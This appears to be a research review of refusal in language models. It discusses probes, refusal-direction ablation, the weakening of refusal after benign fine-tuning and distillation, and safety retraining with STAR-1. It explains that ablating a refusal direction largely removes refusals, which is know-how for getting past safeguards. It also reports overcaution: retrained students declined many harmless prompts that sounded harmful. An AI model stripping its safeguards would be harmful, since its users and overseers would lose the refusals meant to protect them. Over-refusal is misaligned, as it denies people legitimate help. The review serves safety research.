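A linear probe is a simple classifier of a model's activations. To train one, a researcher records the activations for a few hundred prompts labelled harmful or harmless and fits a weight to each coordinate. The probe's score for a new prompt is w · x + b, where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. If the score is positive, the probe classifies the prompt as harmful. Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect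 separation gives 1.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* defines a refusal direction as a chat model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average on harmless ones. If r is this difference scaled to length one, replacing every activation x with x − r(r · x) removes the part of x along r. In ordinary chat models, this largely stops refusals.

A probe shows that activations contain some information, but the model may not use it. Removing a direction changes what the model does, so it is better evidence that the model uses the information. Neither method shows when in training the model acquired what the method detects.

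### Chat models that still recognise harmful requests

A chat model can lose refusals while its activations still differ between harmful and harmless requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to 138 versions of these models fine-tuned on harmless data. Most runs used LoRA and 1,600 examples, and each combination of model and data was run with three random seeds.

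Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if a model complied with at least 10 percentage points more of the harmful requests after fine-tuning than before. On the seven main models, LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions weakened refusal in all 21 runs. Dolly, another general set, weakened it in 18 of 21 runs, and the coding set Code-Alpaca in 15. The median increases in compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points, respectively. GSM8K's mathematics problems weakened refusal in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Medical exam questions did not weaken refusal in any of the models.

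LoRA runs that differed only in their seed gave compliance rates up to 26 points apart. Qwen3-14B, for example, complied with 10%, 13% and 36% of harmful requests after three separate runs on Code-Alpaca. A loss of 10 or 20 points in a single released student could therefore be partly due to chance. The losses of 46 to 58 points in s1.1 and OpenThinker are much larger than this variation.

At the last token of the user's request, probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of at least 0.9987 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, a median of 38% of the original gap between harmful and harmless requests remained in models whose refusal had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less of the gap remained.

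The near-perfect AUC partly reflects the test, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets. On requests from new sources, the original chat models' AUC was only 0.83 to 0.96. Models whose refusal had weakened kept a median of 84% of their separation between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and 46% just before the answer. The contrast between the two points therefore holds, but the models did lose some of their ability to recognize harm.

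These models did lose refusals they once had. The evidence is their behaviour before fine-tuning, which Cao and colleagues measured, rather than the probe results.

An appendix reports the same experiment on DeepSeek's Llama-8B student, which complied with 44% of harmful requests before the extra training. After training on the three instruction sets, its separation at the end of the request stayed intact, but its separation before the answer fell to 60–70%. The pattern appears even in a model with no documented safety tuning. Cao and colleagues could not compare the student's behaviour before and after, because it mostly stopped reasoning after fine-tuning.

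### Base checkpoints show the same signal

Tsatsos trained probes on the exact starting checkpoints of four R1 students, then applied them unchanged to the students and to the instruct models of the same families. The prompts came from XSTest, whose harmless questions use the same alarming words as its harmful ones. For example, "kill" can refer to a Python process or a person. The table gives the probes' AUC on each model.

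| Starting checkpoint | Starting checkpoint's AUC | R1 student's AUC | Instruct model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.872 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.925 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.938 |

This signal is about as strong in the base checkpoints as in the students, so it provides almost no evidence of whether a model ever had safety tuning. A researcher who tested only the students might mistake it for a remnant of that tuning.

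The probes also respond partly to how a prompt sounds. On XSTest they clearly beat a classifier that saw only the text, which reached an AUC of 0.728. On a second set of prompts, the base checkpoints' AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Distillation rotated the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. Directions unrelated to safety, such as one for whether a prompt begins with "How", generally rotated by similar amounts, so this rotation alone does not show that distillation damaged the model's representation of harm.

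*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a better candidate for a sign of safety tuning, which it calls refusal writing. This measures how much more a part of the model raises the probability of refusal words over compliance words for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. Across 18 pairs of base and instruct models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, further training strengthened refusal writing. Harmfulness was already readable in the base models, and further training did not systematically make it more readable.

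The increase was most consistent in the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, where refusal writing rose in all 18 pairs. These modules favoured refusal words 1.1 times as strongly as comparable control words in base models, and 4.2 times as strongly in instruct models.

Strong refusal writing in a student would suggest that some training had taught it to refuse. Weak refusal writing would be ambiguous, since distillation could have reduced it or it could always have been weak. Telling which would require measuring refusal writing in the starting checkpoint too, as it does for refusal rates.

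Even a working refusal mechanism doesn't prove earlier safety tuning, because base checkpoints also refuse some harmful requests and must have some mechanism for doing it. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* extracts a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, the base checkpoint from which DeepSeek trained its 8B student. In three base checkpoints, Yu and colleagues found small circuits that contained less than 1% of the parameters but refused every harmful request when run alone. Disabling these circuits reduced the models' refusals to almost zero.

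### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, argue that unsafe reasoning models have intentions to refuse that are "systematically suppressed". They trained a probe to predict refusals and tracked its score through each model's reasoning. In unsafe models, the score rose, levelled off, and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed text that closes the reasoning. They call this drop the refusal cliff.

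They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of these heads cut the attack success rate to below 10% in poorly aligned models. This is good evidence that the heads reduce refusals in the finished model.

The models tested include DeepSeek's Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B students, all of which started from checkpoints with no safety tuning. Some of the heads that reduce refusals in the distilled models could already have been doing so in those checkpoints, so finding these heads is not evidence that distillation suppressed refusals the models had learned earlier.

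A high probe score during the reasoning may also reflect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse. The probe's refusal examples came from the harmful requests in AdvBench and its other examples came from ordinary conversations, so the two groups differ in subject as well as in whether the model refused. Base checkpoints can also distinguish harmful topics from other topics.

Results from Weng and colleagues make this explanation more plausible. In six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, harmfulness remained readable throughout the reasoning. Refusal writing stayed weak until just before the answer began and then rose sharply, so on this measure there was little refusal to suppress during the reasoning.

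### Refusals that may have come from the teacher

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied when DeepSeek's Llama-8B and Qwen-7B students decide whether to refuse. For each prompt, each student generated five pieces of reasoning and then five answers from each piece. A judge scored the answers from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. Fixing the reasoning roughly halved the average standard deviation of the scores, from 0.212 to 0.108 for the Llama student and from 0.230 to 0.118 for the Qwen student. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the student writes while reasoning.

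On some prompts, the first sentence of the student's reasoning was enough to determine the outcome. One test used a request for instructions on identity theft. The Llama student's average score was 0.00 when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to do this, and 0.98 when it began by trying to figure out how someone might do it. With the same two openings, the Qwen student scored 0.13 and 1.00.

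The two students came from different model families but had the same teacher, DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both may have inherited the link between these openings and refusal from it. If so, the students learned some of their refusals through distillation.

But the wording could have this effect regardless of the teacher, because an opening that states the harmful goal as the writer's own might lead almost any model to continue with instructions. Giving the same openings to the two base checkpoints would show how much of the effect comes from the wording.

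The students also have refusal directions. Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated them by comparing prompts a model consistently refused with prompts it consistently answered. All of these prompts were harmful or borderline, so the comparison is less likely than Yin's to confuse refusal with a harmful topic. Removing the directions made both students more compliant, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also usually lowered their scores on reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

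The same intervention also made GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training, more compliant. A refusal direction that affects behaviour therefore exists in models with and without documented safety tuning, so finding one in an R1 student does not show that its starting checkpoint had been safety-tuned.

### Unsafe answers traced to a "base model"

Pathmanathan and Huang come closest to tracing a behaviour to an earlier stage of training. They fine-tuned students on reasoning about safety policies, an approach called deliberative alignment, and attribute the remaining unsafe answers to the "base model". By this they mean the student before this fine-tuning, and all six were instruct checkpoints, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

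Their evidence is that each student's token probabilities and activations stayed closer to its original version's on unsafe responses than on safe ones.

If the unsafe behaviour was left over from the instruct checkpoint, neither the original safety tuning nor the new training had fully removed it. Alternatively, safe responses may differ more because they follow the distinctive style of the new training data, which discusses policies explicitly. Similarity would then show where the model had not adopted the new style, but not necessarily where the unsafe content came from.

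The method may not work for students that started from base checkpoints. Choosing the least similar response cut the fine-tuned students' unsafe rates by about a third. The same method changed the rates by less than 3% when Pathmanathan and Huang compared pretrained models with their instruct versions. They conclude the effect may be specific to training on reasoning. R1 students combine a base start with reasoning training, so only a direct test could show which result applies to them.

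### Quick repair with 1,000 examples

When a little training makes a student safe, that may suggest the student already knew how to refuse. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) report the best-known result of this kind in *STAR-1*. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer about 41,000 harmful requests while reasoning over a written safety policy. They then had GPT-4o score the responses and kept 1,000 of those with top marks.

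They fine-tuned five R1 students on this set for five epochs. The table gives the average percentage of responses that Llama Guard classified as safe on four tests.

| R1 student | Instruct model | Student before STAR-1 | Student after STAR-1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 81.6 | 35.8 | 90.3 | 54.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 | 47.9 |
| Llama-8B | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen-14B | 86.5 | 64.5 | 95.6 | 31.1 |
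| Qwen-32B | 88.0 | 68.4 | 96.1 | 27.7 |

The reported 40% improvement is the average of these gains in percentage points. The students' reasoning scores fell by only 1.1 points on average. Part of the safety gain came from excessive caution. Two of the retrained students answered only 68.9% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Adding harmless examples to the training data raised this to 78.1% but lowered their safety from 94.0% to 90.3%.

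Wang and colleagues describe STAR-1 as improving safety, while other papers, including Yin and colleagues' study and China Unicom's, call similar training restoration or repair. None of the five students in the table started from the instruct model in its row, so STAR-1 may have been the first training designed to teach them refusal. Reading the table from left to right still shows why other papers use those terms, because safety seems to fall from the instruct model to the student and then recover after a short course of training.

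The 14B and 32B students gained less from STAR-1 than the smaller students, but they had higher scores beforehand, which left less room to improve. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gains partly to larger models' more comprehensive alignment, although these two students started from checkpoints with no documented alignment training.

A model's safety can improve quickly without earlier safety tuning. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) reports that base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma became much less harmful when forced to begin their responses with a refusal. A few opening words can make a large difference, and a small dataset could teach a model to produce them. Kim and Kim's experiment with Mistral's base checkpoint, described earlier, is more direct evidence, because the checkpoint complied with almost no harmful requests after training on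 a similarly small dataset.

The speed of repair also depends on the data. SafeChain, the safety dataset released by Jiang and colleagues, raised the 7B student's average from 45.4% to 67.1% with 1,000 examples and to 70.6% with 40,000. STAR-1 raised it to 93.3% with 1,000. Quick repair therefore does not show that a student already knew how to refuse, since the two datasets would lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

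STAR-1 may work so well on R1 students because R1 generated both the new examples and the students' original training data. Removing the reasoning from STAR-1 cut the 7B student's final score from 93.3% to 79.2%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which does not normally write out its reasoning, scored higher without the reasoning (97.5%) than with it (93.8%). Familiarity with the format could explain some of the speed.

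### A control with the untouched base checkpoint

Wang and colleagues trained both R1 students and instruct models on STAR-1, but no base checkpoints. To fill this gap, researchers could fine-tune Qwen2.5-Math-7B on STAR-1 with the settings used for DeepSeek's 7B student, then run the same four tests on both models.

If the base checkpoint also reached about 93%, STAR-1's success could be explained without hidden knowledge of refusal from either safety tuning or distillation. A much lower score would be harder to interpret, because distillation could have taught the student something about refusing, or only how to follow instructions and reason in R1's format. The base checkpoint might also score well only because it writes incoherent text or refuses harmless requests too, so its answers would need to be checked for both.

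A second experiment could test whether earlier safety tuning makes refusal easier to relearn. OpenThinker-7B started from the instruct checkpoint Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A researcher could train a new student from the base checkpoint Qwen2.5-7B on the same reasoning data, then train both students on 10, 50, 100 and 1,000 safety examples, measuring their refusal rates after each amount. If OpenThinker-7B needed far fewer examples to reach the same refusal rate, fast relearning would be some evidence of earlier safety tuning. If both improved equally fast, researchers could not use relearning speed to tell whether a student had lost its refusals or never had them.
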